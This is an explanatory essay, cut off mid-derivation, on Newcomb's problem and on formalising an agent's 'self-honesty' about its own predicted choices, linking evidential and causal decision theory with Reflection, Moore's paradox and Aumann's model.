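# Self-honesty as a postulate in formal models of agents who predict their own choices

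## Newcomb's problem and an agent that reasons about its own choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the agent's choice. If the predictor predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows these rules and how accurate the predictor is, but doesn't know which prediction it made. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

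An agent who thinks through Newcomb's problem will usually form a view about what it is going to do. Since the predictor was forecasting that choice, the agent can infer something about the box from its view. Self-honesty is roughly the assumption that the agent believes the conclusion it has reached about its own choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether a formal model should make this assumption and what it would imply for Newcomb's problem, though they usually use other names for it.

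William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) was the first published discussion of it. Martin Gardner wrote about it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and readers sent in more than 650 pages of letters. Gardner printed Nozick's reply to the letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* in March 1974.

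### The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy

A denotes the agent's act, with A=1 for taking only the opaque box and A=2 for taking both. The act and the contents of the opaque box together determine what the agent gets.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| A=1 (one box) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A=2 (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The standard version adds that the agent cares only about money and values each extra dollar equally.

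The predictor's accuracy, p, is the probability that its prediction matches the agent's choice. In the simplest version, p is the same whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent knows its value. In Nozick's version, the predictor has never made a mistake as far as the agent knows, but the agent believes only that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct. An accuracy of 0.99 fits that description and keeps the arithmetic easy. To rule out randomizing as a way to avoid being predicted, Nozick also specified that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will base its choice on a random event, such as a coin toss.

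Cr stands for credence, the agent's degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cr(full) is the agent's credence that the opaque box holds the million. Cr(full | A=1) is the agent's conditional credence that the box is full, supposing the agent takes one box. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.99, Cr(full | A=1) is 0.99 and Cr(full | A=2) is 0.01.

### Two calculations

Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. To apply it, the agent weights each payoff by its conditional credence, supposing each act in turn:

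- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a very wide margin, and it would still win with a much less accurate predictor. For any accuracy p, the expected value is $1,000,000p for one-boxing and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p for two-boxing, so one-boxing is better whenever p exceeds 0.5005, just above chance. Many of Gardner's correspondents worked out this threshold for themselves.

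Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot affect. The agent cannot affect the contents of the box, so it evaluates both acts with the same credence, c, that the box is full.

- One box: $1,000,000c
- Both boxes: $1,001,000c + $1,000(1 − c) = $1,000,000c + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever c is, and the accuracy p does not appear in the calculation. The payoff table shows the same result without any probabilities, since the lower entry in each column is $1,000 larger than the upper one. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

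Both rules multiply payoffs by probabilities and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates how they differ with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second toss will land heads, because it suggests that the coin favours heads, but the first toss does not cause the second result. Similarly, one-boxing is evidence that the million is in the box but does not cause it to be there. In statistical terms, according to Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the evidential rule compares the average payoffs of agents who in fact one-box and agents who in fact two-box. The causal rule compares the averages that would result if an outside intervention set everyone's act to one or the other.

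### Why each side finds its answer obvious

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz presents the case for taking one box by pointing to the people who have already faced the predictor. Nearly all the one-boxers left with $1 million, and most of the two-boxers left with $1,000. If the only aim is money, it seems perverse to join the second group on purpose. Some of Gardner's readers took the dominance argument for taking both boxes as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick corrected them, explaining that someone who accepts the argument fully expects to end up with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

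The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty. Schwarz imagines a friend who has seen inside the box and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, because taking both yields an extra thousand either way. The agent already knows what the advice would be, and so would seem to have every reason to follow it even if no such friend exists. One-boxers do tend to end up richer, but Schwarz reports the standard reply that those who won a million had it in front of them before they chose, just as people who fly business class are richer than average without the ticket having made them rich.

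Nozick defended this line with a medical case in the reply that Gardner printed. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried the gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also produces a taste for scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called the reasoning that he should therefore take up baseball "perfectly wild", since no career can change who someone's father was. But he did not think the comparison settled Newcomb's problem, because whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently. He thought that anyone who offers a parallel case should explain why the original is less clear. That seems right, so the medical case mainly counts against the general principle that an act's being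 good news is always a reason to do it.

Sjölander makes the one-boxers' appeal to results more exact by asking which rule a policy-maker should want a whole population to follow. The paper assumes that agents have accurate beliefs about the population and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box. With the standard payoffs, evidential agents do better on average if following their rule instead of the causal one lowers the chance of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). A causal theorist can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, but a mistake to one-box once the boxes are in place. The dispute is about the act at the moment of choice, so the facts about who gets rich don't settle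 which calculation is right.

People have never agreed on whether to take one box or both. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. But in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% chose both boxes and 31% chose one.

### What the agent learns by reasoning

The causal calculation treats c as given. It has to be the same number for both acts, but nothing so far determines what the number is or prevents it from changing while the agent thinks. For an agent that has credences about its own act (some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent should have any), c follows from those credences and the accuracy of the predictor:

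c = p × Cr(A=1) + (1 − p) × Cr(A=2)

The box is full either because the agent will take one box and the predictor got it right, or because the agent will take both and the predictor got it wrong. With p at 0.99, the causal values then look like this:

| What the agent believes about its act | c | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it will take both | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
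| Evenly divided | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Certain that it will take one | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

Two-boxing has the same $1,000 advantage in every row, but the sum the agent expects to take home changes by $980,000 depending on what it believes about itself. The table also contains the two evidential values, $990,000 for one box in the bottom row and $11,000 for both in the top row. They appear there because, as Skyrms (1990) states in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, the evidential value of any act equals its causal value recalculated on the supposition that the agent performs it. The evidential rule compares one figure from the bottom row with one from the top, while the causal rule compares two figures in the same row.

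An agent can move from one row to another just by thinking, without opening a box or hearing from a friend. Skyrms models an agent who performs an experiment before choosing and adjusts its credences to the result. He says the experiment might consist "of just sitting and thinking", provided that deliberation generates new information. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* also studies deliberation in Newcomb's problem as a process that unfolds over time. Each of the two calculations above leaves out this process and derives a verdict from the agent's credences at a single moment.

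Suppose, then, that the agent's reasoning reaches a conclusion about what it will do. Call the conclusion D, with D=1 if the reasoning concludes that the agent will take one box and D=2 if it concludes that the agent will take both. D needs its own letter because it can differ from A. (Sjölander's paper uses D for something else, the decision theory that an agent follows.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who comes to a flooded stretch of road. She decides that the detour would take too long and concludes that she will drive through. Halfway across, the engine floods and she wades back, so her conclusion was false. The encyclopedia uses the example to show that a decision can fail to produce the act it selects, so a sensible driver weighs the chance of getting stuck before she decides.

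An ordinary slip can make an agent's act differ from its choice. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to confess and each believes that either of them might slip and do the opposite of what he chose. Armendt accepts that a rational human being will not carry out every choice perfectly. The prisoners' tendencies to slip are also correlated, so neither can learn everything relevant about the other's behaviour by examining his own beliefs, desires and deliberation. The same could hold in Newcomb's problem. The predictor forecasts the act, so if it can foresee slips, an agent that concludes D=2 but takes one box by mistake may well find the million there.

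A gap between an agent's forecast of its choice and the choice itself can also come from how a modeller builds the agent. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) divides an agent into an epistemic system, which estimates what would happen under each option, and a decision system, which chooses. Hoang proves that in some problems resembling Newcomb's, the epistemic system must expect the agent to make a choice that is bad by that system's own estimates. Because one system forecasts the act and the other chooses it, a modeller has to show or assume that the forecast matches the act.

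The payoffs depend on A and on the prediction. While the agent is still deliberating, it does not know A. Its reasoning can give it at most D, which is informative about the box only to the extent that D is a good guide to A. An agent that has just concluded D=2 could take that conclusion at face value and set c close to 0.01, or it could regard the conclusion as a thought it may not act on and leave c at 0.5. The payoff table and the predictor's accuracy are the same in both cases, and neither determines which credence the agent should have.

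## What it means for an agent to be honest with its own reasoning

A postulate of self-honesty would determine how much an agent's conclusion about its act should change its credence that the opaque box is full. An exact statement of the postulate has to distinguish between noticing what one has concluded, expecting to act on it, and acting on it. Ordinary talk of "knowing what I'm going to do" does not separate the three.

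### Access, trust and follow-through

An agent has *access* to its conclusions if it believes that its reasoning reached a conclusion exactly when it did. For a = 1 or 2:

Cr(D=a) = 1 if and only if D=a

The "if and only if" excludes two mistakes. The agent might overlook a conclusion that it has reached, or it might credit itself with one that it has not. Access does not require the agent to have concluded anything yet, and an agent that is still thinking has access as long as it doesn't believe that it has finished. (A credence of exactly 1 keeps the algebra short, but a credence close to 1 would serve as well.)

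*Trust* concerns the step from conclusion to act. Given that its reasoning concluded it will do something, a trusting agent is confident that it will do it:

Cr(A=a | D=a) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a small margin for doubt, set at 0.01 in the examples below. Because this is a conditional credence, an agent can have trust before it has concluded anything, just as someone who has not yet made a promise can be sure they would keep any promise they made.

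*Follow-through* means that the agent's action matches the conclusion of its reasoning about what it would do, so A=D. It constrains the agent's behaviour but not its beliefs.

Once the agent has reached a conclusion, access and trust together determine, to within the margin ε, what it believes about its act. Its credence that it will take both boxes is

Cr(A=2) = Cr(A=2 | D=2) × Cr(D=2) + Cr(A=2 | D=1) × Cr(D=1)

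If D=2 and the agent has access, Cr(D=2) is 1 and Cr(D=1) is 0. The second product in the expansion of Cr(A=2) is then 0, so Cr(A=2) equals Cr(A=2 | D=2), which is at least 0.99 for a trusting agent.

Each of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. Suppose three people face Newcomb's problem and have all concluded D=2.

Ada reasoned her way to two-boxing last night. This morning she can't remember her conclusion and thinks either answer equally likely. She is sure that she will do whatever she concluded, and when she gets to the table, last night's plan still leads her to take both boxes. She has trust and follow-through but lacks access to her conclusion. A program would have the same fault if its planner sent a result straight to a robot arm without updating the program's beliefs.

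Tess knows that she concluded D=2, but she doesn't trust herself to act on it. She thinks there is an even chance that she will lose her nerve and leave the thousand behind. In fact, she always acts on her conclusions, and she takes both boxes.

Fay concludes that she should take both boxes. She has access, because she knows what she concluded, and trust, because she is 99% sure that she will act on it. But she lacks follow-through, because she then takes only the opaque box. Armendt allows that even a rational person can make this kind of slip.

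| | Credence that D=2 | Credence in taking both, given D=2 | Credence in taking both | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | Takes both |
| Tess | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Takes both |
| Fay | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Takes one |

Ada's 0.50 assumes that she would be equally sure of acting on the opposite conclusion, so it equals 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5. Ada and Tess are equally unsure of what they will do, but different information would help them. If a friend reminded Ada what she had concluded, her credence in taking both would rise to 0.99. The same reminder would not change Tess's credence, because she would need to look at her own record.

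### A strict and a calibrated reading

On the strict reading, an agent is self-honest if it has access to what its own reasoning concluded about its choice and believes that conclusion. Fay is self-honest in this sense even though her belief turned out to be false, much as an honest witness can be mistaken. Ada and Tess are not, although both did what they had concluded they would do.

The calibrated reading keeps access and replaces trust with a credence that matches how reliably the agent acts on its conclusions. If r is the probability that the agent does a when it has concluded that it will do a, the requirement is

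Cr(A=a | D=a) = r

For an agent that always follows through, r is 1. The calibrated reading then requires a credence of 1, which also satisfies the strict reading. The two differ here only in that the strict reading allows a little doubt. Tess fails both, because her reliability is 1 and her credence is 0.5.

Suppose an agent acts on its conclusions only six times in ten. The calibrated reading requires it to have a credence of 0.6 that it will do what it has concluded, and the strict reading requires at least 0.99, so no credence satisfies both. The readings conflict whenever r is below 1 − ε, though the conflict matters little when r is 0.98 and a great deal when it is 0.6. A spectator with the strict credence of 0.99 would think 99 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the agent does as it concluded, but would lose an average of 39 cents on each ticket bought at that price.

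An agent can also be more reliable after one conclusion than after another. Seeing the loose thousand might tempt an agent away from one-boxing three times in ten but never away from two-boxing. If the agent is calibrated, it would be 70% confident of one-boxing once it has concluded D=1, and certain of two-boxing once it has concluded D=2.

A single failure doesn't show which kind of agent Fay is. If she makes her mistake once in a hundred times, 0.99 was the right credence, and she was self-honest on both readings but unlucky. If she makes it four times in ten, she satisfies the strict reading only by ignoring her own habits.

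That last case makes "honesty" an odd name for the strict reading. Most people would not call someone honest with himself if he had broken five New Year's resolutions in a row and was certain of keeping the sixth. The strict reading is easier to defend as a shortcut. Formal models often stipulate that the agent carries out whatever it decides, and for such an agent a calibrated credence is automatically a trusting one. A modeller can therefore derive the strict postulate from calibration and reliability, which makes it clear which assumption to question if a result looks wrong. Some philosophers would object to separating these two assumptions, because they think a person who predicts his own failure has not really made up his mind. Their argument depends on what people who often fail to follow through may believe about themselves, which is the subject of "Whether an agent can disbelieve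 its own reasoning".

### A close match under another description

"Self-honesty" is not a standard name in decision theory for either reading. A blog post by thiagovscoelho (2026), in *Newcomb’s problem is incoherent*, comes close to the strict postulate without using the word. It lists four assumptions:

- We know that the predictor is accurate.
- We know that we will do whatever we think best.
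- We know what we think best.
- We do not know what the predictor predicted.

An agent for whom the first three assumptions hold can work out the prediction. If it knows that it thinks two-boxing is best, and that it does what it thinks best, it knows that it will take both boxes. If it also knows that the predictor is accurate, it knows that the predictor foresaw this, which contradicts the fourth assumption. The same reasoning applies if it thinks one-boxing is best. thiagovscoelho concludes that no situation can satisfy all four assumptions and that Newcomb's problem is therefore incoherent.

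Knowing what one thinks best is a form of access. Knowing that one will do it combines trust with follow-through, since one can only know what is true. The fit is imperfect because D is a conclusion about what the agent *will* do, while the blog post is about what the agent thinks *best*. A weak-willed agent could judge one-boxing best and still correctly conclude that it will take both boxes.

The charge of incoherence seems premature. The four assumptions contradict each other only if they all hold at the same time, and an agent could be ignorant of the prediction when it starts reasoning and nearly sure of it by the end. The usual statement of the problem doesn't require the agent to still be ignorant once it has finished reasoning. And if the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent that is sure of its act still doesn't know what the prediction was, but only has a credence of 0.99. But the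 argument does show how much an agent with access and trust can learn about the box, and that anyone who wants to keep the agent ignorant has to give up either access or trust.

### The Reflection principle

Among established principles, the one most like trust is Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984). It relates an agent's credences now to the credences it will have later. For any proposition E and any number x:

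Cr_now(E | Cr_later(E) = x) = x

Supposing that I will later be 80% confident of rain, I should be 80% confident of rain now. This is plausible if I think of my later self as knowing everything I know now and a bit more.

An agent about to think through Newcomb's problem can apply Reflection to its own act. Suppose it expects to end up with a credence of either 0.99 or 0.01 that it will take both boxes, and considers the two equally likely. Under Reflection, its present credence is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. The agent is evenly divided about what it will do, even though it expects to be nearly certain soon.

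Reflection by itself does not produce trust, because it contains no term for what the agent's reasoning concluded. Deriving trust requires the further assumption that the agent's later credence in A=a will be x exactly when it has concluded D=a. The agent will then have credence x in the same circumstances in which it has concluded D=a, so Reflection yields Cr_now(A=a | D=a) = x. An agent that satisfies Reflection and expects to believe its conclusions after reaching them must therefore already trust them beforehand. But x could be any number. If Tess is at 0.5 now and expects to be at 0.5 whatever she concludes, she satisfies Reflection because she agrees with her later self, yet she has no trust in her conclusions.

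In other respects Reflection is far more demanding than self-honesty. It applies to every proposition, including ones about the weather or the stock market, and it requires deference to a state of mind the agent hasn't yet reached. This second feature has drawn most of the criticism. According to van Fraassen (1995), the critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgement. If Ulysses expects to be sure, while the Sirens are singing, that it is safe to steer towards them, he shouldn't be sure of it now. In the same paper van Fraassen proposed a more general version, in which an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may come to hold. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the original principle as one about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general,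 and adds a similar backward-looking principle.

If Reflection covers only favourable changes, an agent defers to its later self only as far as it expects that self to be in good order. The calibrated reading of self-honesty applies the same kind of restriction to the step from conclusion to act. An agent that acts on its conclusions six times in ten may reason faultlessly and still fail at that step, whereas Ulysses goes wrong earlier, when he forms his later belief. He could be a poor judge of the Sirens and still be an excellent judge of whether he will do what he has decided, so a case against Reflection is not automatically a case against trust.

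Some philosophers have tried to derive Reflection from the ordinary rule for revising credences in response to evidence. These derivations assume that the agent can tell what its own credences are and how it will revise them, which is doubtful for people. Self-honesty requires a narrower assumption, that the agent can tell what it has concluded about one choice.

### Moore's paradox

An agent that refuses to believe its own conclusion may seem to be contradicting itself. The best-known case of something like self-contradiction in belief is Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. It concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". With B for "I believe that", the sentence has the form

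p and not-Bp

A stronger variant, "It is raining, but I believe that it is not raining", has the form p and B(not-p). Either sentence could be true without logical contradiction, because people often fail to believe truths. It is ordinary to say "It was raining, but I did not believe it", but it is absurd to assert or believe the present-tense version about oneself.

Philosophers have not agreed on an explanation, but the trouble shows when somebody believes both halves of the first sentence. She believes that it is raining, and she also believes that she does not believe it. The second belief is false because she holds the first. So nobody can believe the whole sentence without being wrong about what they believe.

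Compare two things that Tess might say:

- "I will take both boxes, but I do not believe that I will."
- "My reasoning concluded that I will take both boxes, but I do not believe that I will."

The sentence about what Tess will do, A=2 and not-B(A=2), is a case of Moore's paradox. The sentence about what her reasoning concluded has a different form, D=2 and not-B(A=2). Tess can believe both halves of this second sentence and be right about her own mind in both, because she can report her reasoning's conclusion without endorsing it. People often do this, as when someone concludes that he will go to the gym tomorrow and adds that he doubts it.

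Whether Moore's paradox supports trust therefore depends on what concluding is. If concluding that one will take both boxes means coming to believe it, then D=2 already implies B(A=2). Tess's remark about her reasoning would be false, and trust would not need a postulate. If concluding is more like reaching the last line of a calculation on paper, which one may or may not accept, Moore's paradox gives Tess no reason to accept it. The calculation is the better comparison here, because D stands for the action the agent predicts by reasoning, and the agent can doubt that prediction. A philosopher who thinks of reasoning as a way of forming beliefs will find that doubt much stranger.

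A future-tense version of Moore's sentence shows how close the two principles are: "It will rain tomorrow, and tomorrow I will be certain that it isn't raining." Setting x = 0 in the formula for Reflection gives a credence of 0 in rain, on the supposition that one's later credence in it will be 0. An agent that satisfies Reflection therefore gives this sentence no credence. But a sentence of this kind can be reasonable, because it describes a mistake that one has not yet made. Ulysses, for example, can sensibly think that the Sirens will be dangerous and that he will be certain they are not.

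### Players who know their own actions

Game theorists often assume outright that an agent knows what it does. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, builds a model around a set of possible states of the world. Each state is a complete description, down to the action that every player chooses in it. A player's information divides the states into cells, and the player knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell apart the states within it. Aumann then makes what he calls the "modest assumption that each player i knows which action he chooses". Formally, if s(w) is the player's action in state w:

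If w and w′ are in the same cell of the player's information, then s(w) = s(w′)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Proposition 3.11* restates the theorem with the same condition, that a player's strategy is constant over each cell.

Newcomb's problem has four states in this notation, since the agent takes one box or two and the opaque box is full or empty. If the agent's information separates the one-boxing states from the two-boxing states, the agent knows its act but not the contents of the box, and the assumption holds. If all four states lie in a single cell, the agent doesn't know what it is doing, and the assumption fails.

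This model has no D, so there is no gap between a conclusion and an act. A player who takes both boxes is certain of taking both, and is right. The model therefore requires more than either reading of self-honesty, because Fay can satisfy both readings and still be wrong about what she will do. Reflection and the diagnosis of Moore's paradox don't guarantee that an agent is right about its act either, because Reflection ties credences to other credences, and the diagnosis concerns what a person believes about her own beliefs.

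Aumann's main theorem, which is about correlated equilibrium, relies on this assumption. In a correlated equilibrium, a chance device privately suggests an action to each player, and no player can gain by departing from the suggestion while the others follow theirs. One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which two players each choose to yield or dare. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, they get nothing. Suppose the device picks one of the three outcomes other than mutual daring, each with probability 1/3. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, and so expects 4 from yielding and 3.5 from daring. A player told to dare knows that the other will yield, and so gets 7 by daring instead of 6 by yielding. Neither player has a reason to disobey, and each can expect 5 on average.

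The theorem states that if the players start from the same probabilities over states, and each maximizes his expected payoff given his information in every state, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. The proof must show that no player would gain from a policy such as "whenever I would yield, dare instead". A player can follow that policy only if he can tell when he is about to yield. His action is the same throughout each cell of his information partition, so the policy also prescribes a single action in each cell. He already maximizes his expected payoff in each cell, so he can't gain by switching to the policy. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann’s Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes the broader lesson drawn from the theorem and argues that rational players need not end up in correlated equilibrium.

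Aumann himself points out a case in which the assumption "seems formally incorrect". A player might commit himself irrevocably to a randomized strategy before he sees the outcome, and then he doesn't know which action he will take. Aumann's remedy is to count the commitment itself as an action. That works for a coin toss because the player chooses to commit to it, but it would not help with Fay, who never chose to leave the thousand behind.

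In the game of chicken, a player's own action indicates what the other player will do, so a player who dares can be certain that his opponent is yielding. Aumann anticipates the worry that this makes a player's choice evidence about other people. He replies that the player learns from the information that led to his choice, rather than from the choice itself. In chicken, that information is the private suggestion he receives. The player in Newcomb's problem receives no suggestion, so if he can learn which prediction to expect, he must learn it from the course of his own reasoning. He can do that only if he notices where his reasoning ended and takes its conclusion as some guide to what he will do.

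## Why a verdict on Newcomb's problem may need the postulate

Two conditional credences measure how far an agent treats its own conclusion as a guide to its act:

q1 = Cr(A=1 | D=1)

q2 = Cr(A=1 | D=2)

The term q1 is the agent's credence that it will take one box if it concludes that it will. The term q2 is its credence that it will take one box even if it concludes that it will take both. A trusting agent has q1 near 1 and q2 near 0. Tess, who doubts that she would go through with taking both boxes, has a q2 of 0.5.

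An agent can hold both credences while it is still thinking. These credences and the predictor's accuracy determine whether evidential or causal decision theory favours one conclusion over the other. The derivation below does not come from the literature, although each step is standard.

### Comparing the two conclusions

An agent does not pick a conclusion the way it picks up a box. But one can still ask which conclusion would be better news for it, and which would have better effects. The derivation makes two assumptions about the predictor. One is that it tracks the act, so Cr(full | A=1) = p and Cr(full | A=2) = 1 − p. The other is that once the act is given, the conclusion carries no further information about the box:

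Cr(full | A=a, D=d) = Cr(full | A=a)

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) makes a broader version of this second assumption part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. Given the act, nothing the agent knows, including how its own deliberation is going, should change its credence that the prediction is correct. Neal uses a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger to illustrate how this condition can fail. The predictor asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so before choosing she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Neal argues that she does not face Newcomb's problem, and that her situation is more like one in which both boxes are transparent.

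Given these assumptions, the evidential value of each conclusion is an average of the values of the two acts, which are $1,000,000p for one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000p for both. The weights are the agent's credences about what it will do after reaching that conclusion:

- Concluding "one box": q1 × 1,000,000p + (1 − q1) × (1,001,000 − 1,000,000p)
- Concluding "both": q2 × 1,000,000p + (1 − q2) × (1,001,000 − 1,000,000p)

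Subtracting the second line from the first gives the evidential gain from concluding "one box" instead of "both":

(q1 − q2) × [1,000,000(2p − 1) − 1,000]

Suppose that p is 0.99, q1 is 0.6 and q2 is 0.2. If the agent concludes "one box", its credence that the opaque box is full is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. It expects $598,000 from that box and $400 from the 0.4 chance that it will also take the visible $1,000. If it concludes "both", its credence that the opaque box is full is 0.206, and it expects $206,000 from that box and $800 from the visible $1,000. The difference between the totals is $391,600, which agrees with the formula.

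The causal calculation again uses a fixed credence c that the box is full. The agent expects $1,000,000c from the opaque box whatever it concludes, so the conclusions differ only in how likely they are to lead it to take the visible thousand:

- Concluding "one box": 1,000,000c + 1,000(1 − q1)
- Concluding "both": 1,000,000c + 1,000(1 − q2)

The causal gain from concluding "one box" is therefore −1,000(q1 − q2). For this to hold, q1 and q2 must measure what a conclusion causes as well as what it indicates. If some habit produced both the conclusion and the act, the two could match perfectly without either causing the other. The evidential gain would then be unchanged, but the causal gain would be zero.

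With p at 0.99, four kinds of agent compare as follows:

| How the agent regards its conclusions | q1 | q2 | Evidential gain from concluding "one box" | Causal gain from concluding "one box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to act on them | 1 | 0 | $979,000 | −$1,000 |
| Somewhat likely to act on them | 0.6 | 0.2 | $391,600 | −$400 |
| No guide to what it will do | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 | $0 |
| Certain to do the opposite | 0 | 1 | −$979,000 | $1,000 |

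An agent that is certain to act on its conclusions gets the familiar verdicts. On the evidential rule it should conclude that it will take one box, and on the causal rule that it will take both. If the agent thinks its conclusions are no guide to its acts, neither rule favors either conclusion, even though the predictor's accuracy and the payoffs have not changed. If the agent expects to do the opposite of what it concludes, both verdicts reverse. On the evidential rule, it should then conclude that it will take both boxes, since that would be a sign that it is about to take one box and find the million.

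The postulate does not make either theory more plausible. The factor (q1 − q2) multiplies both gains, so the disagreement between the theories grows when an agent starts to trust its conclusions. The disagreement comes from the term in square brackets, which appears only in the evidential formula and is positive whenever p exceeds 0.5005.

### How much trust a verdict needs

The signs in the table depend only on whether q1 is greater than q2, so a verdict requires less than the strict reading of self-honesty. With a margin for doubt of 0.01, a trusting agent has a q1 of at least 0.99 and a q2 of at most 0.01, so its evidential gain is at least $959,420 and its causal loss at least $980. But an agent with a q1 of 0.51 and a q2 of 0.50 would get verdicts in the same direction, though the gain and loss would be much smaller.

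The calibrated reading does not guarantee a verdict. If an agent is equally reliable after either conclusion, then q1 = r and q2 = 1 − r, and the gap between them is 2r − 1. An agent that acts on its conclusions six times in ten has an evidential gain of $195,800 and a causal loss of $200. At five times in ten, both are zero, and neither rule favours a conclusion because the calibrated agent is honest about its poor record.

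Access does not appear in either formula, but it affects when the agent can use them. A conditional credence is usually defined as a ratio, so q2 is Cr(A=1 and D=2) divided by Cr(D=2). Once an agent with access has concluded D=1, its credence in D=2 is 0 and the ratio is undefined. It therefore has to compare the conclusions while both are still open. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the same difficulty for acts, using an evidential agent called Eve. If Eve is already certain that she will take one box, she cannot condition on taking both, and she takes one box because she has nothing to compare it with. Hoang argues in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* that an epistemic system with perfect knowledge of the agent's decision cannot reason about the alternatives. One way out is to treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation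 and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price trace this approach back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

Liu and Price also discuss Efficacy, the named principle that comes closest to trust. It comes from James Joyce, a causal decision theorist who distinguishes deciding to do something from doing it. Efficacy requires the agent to be certain that deciding on an act will cause it to perform the act, and that deciding against the act will cause it not to. If the agent's conclusions are also its decisions, this is the first row of the table, read causally. Joyce considers the principle necessary to explain what it is for an agent to regard an act as under its control.

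If Joyce is right, an agent with q1 equal to q2 doesn't see the choice of boxes as up to it, and the idea of facing a choice involves some degree of trust. But D is a conclusion about what the agent *will* do, and a person can predict an act without having decided to do it. Efficacy supports trust only for agents that settle what they will do by reaching that conclusion.

### Predictors that read acts and predictors that read conclusions

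The derivation assumes a predictor that tracks the act. A predictor might track the conclusion instead, filling the opaque box if it foresees that the agent's reasoning will end at "one box", whatever the agent goes on to do. If each kind of predictor is perfect, the payoffs are:

| Conclusion | Act | Predictor reads the act | Predictor reads the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D=1 | A=1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
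| D=1 | A=2 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| D=2 | A=1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| D=2 | A=2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Fay, who concluded that she would take both boxes and then took one, would get $1,000,000 from a predictor that forecasts actions and nothing from one that reads conclusions. An agent that concludes "one box" and takes both gets $1,001,000 only from the predictor that reads conclusions. Follow-through rules out both mismatches between conclusion and action, so the agent gets the same amount from either predictor. Trust alone would not rule them out, because an agent can be sure that it will take one box and still take both.

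*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case* considers whether someone could collect $1,001,000 by holding that one-boxing is correct and then taking both boxes. The essay compares this person to a program that has one instruction to print "I will 1-box" when asked what it would do in Newcomb's problem, and a second to take both boxes when it actually faces the problem. A programmer who read the whole code would see the second instruction and leave the opaque box empty. In another version, the predictor's brain scanner is broken, so the predictor asks the person what he would do, fills the boxes accordingly and leaves. According to the essay, one-boxers and two-boxers would then both advise saying "one box" and taking both.

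A spoken answer is easier to fake than a conclusion. The person with the broken scanner can lie, but to fool a predictor that reads conclusions, an agent must conclude "I will take one box" and then take both. The toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays someone for intending to drink a poison and not for drinking it, raises the same difficulty.

Replacing the predictor also changes what the evidential verdict needs. If the predictor forecasts the agent's conclusion with accuracy p, the evidential gain from concluding "one box" becomes

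1,000,000(2p − 1) − 1,000(q1 − q2)

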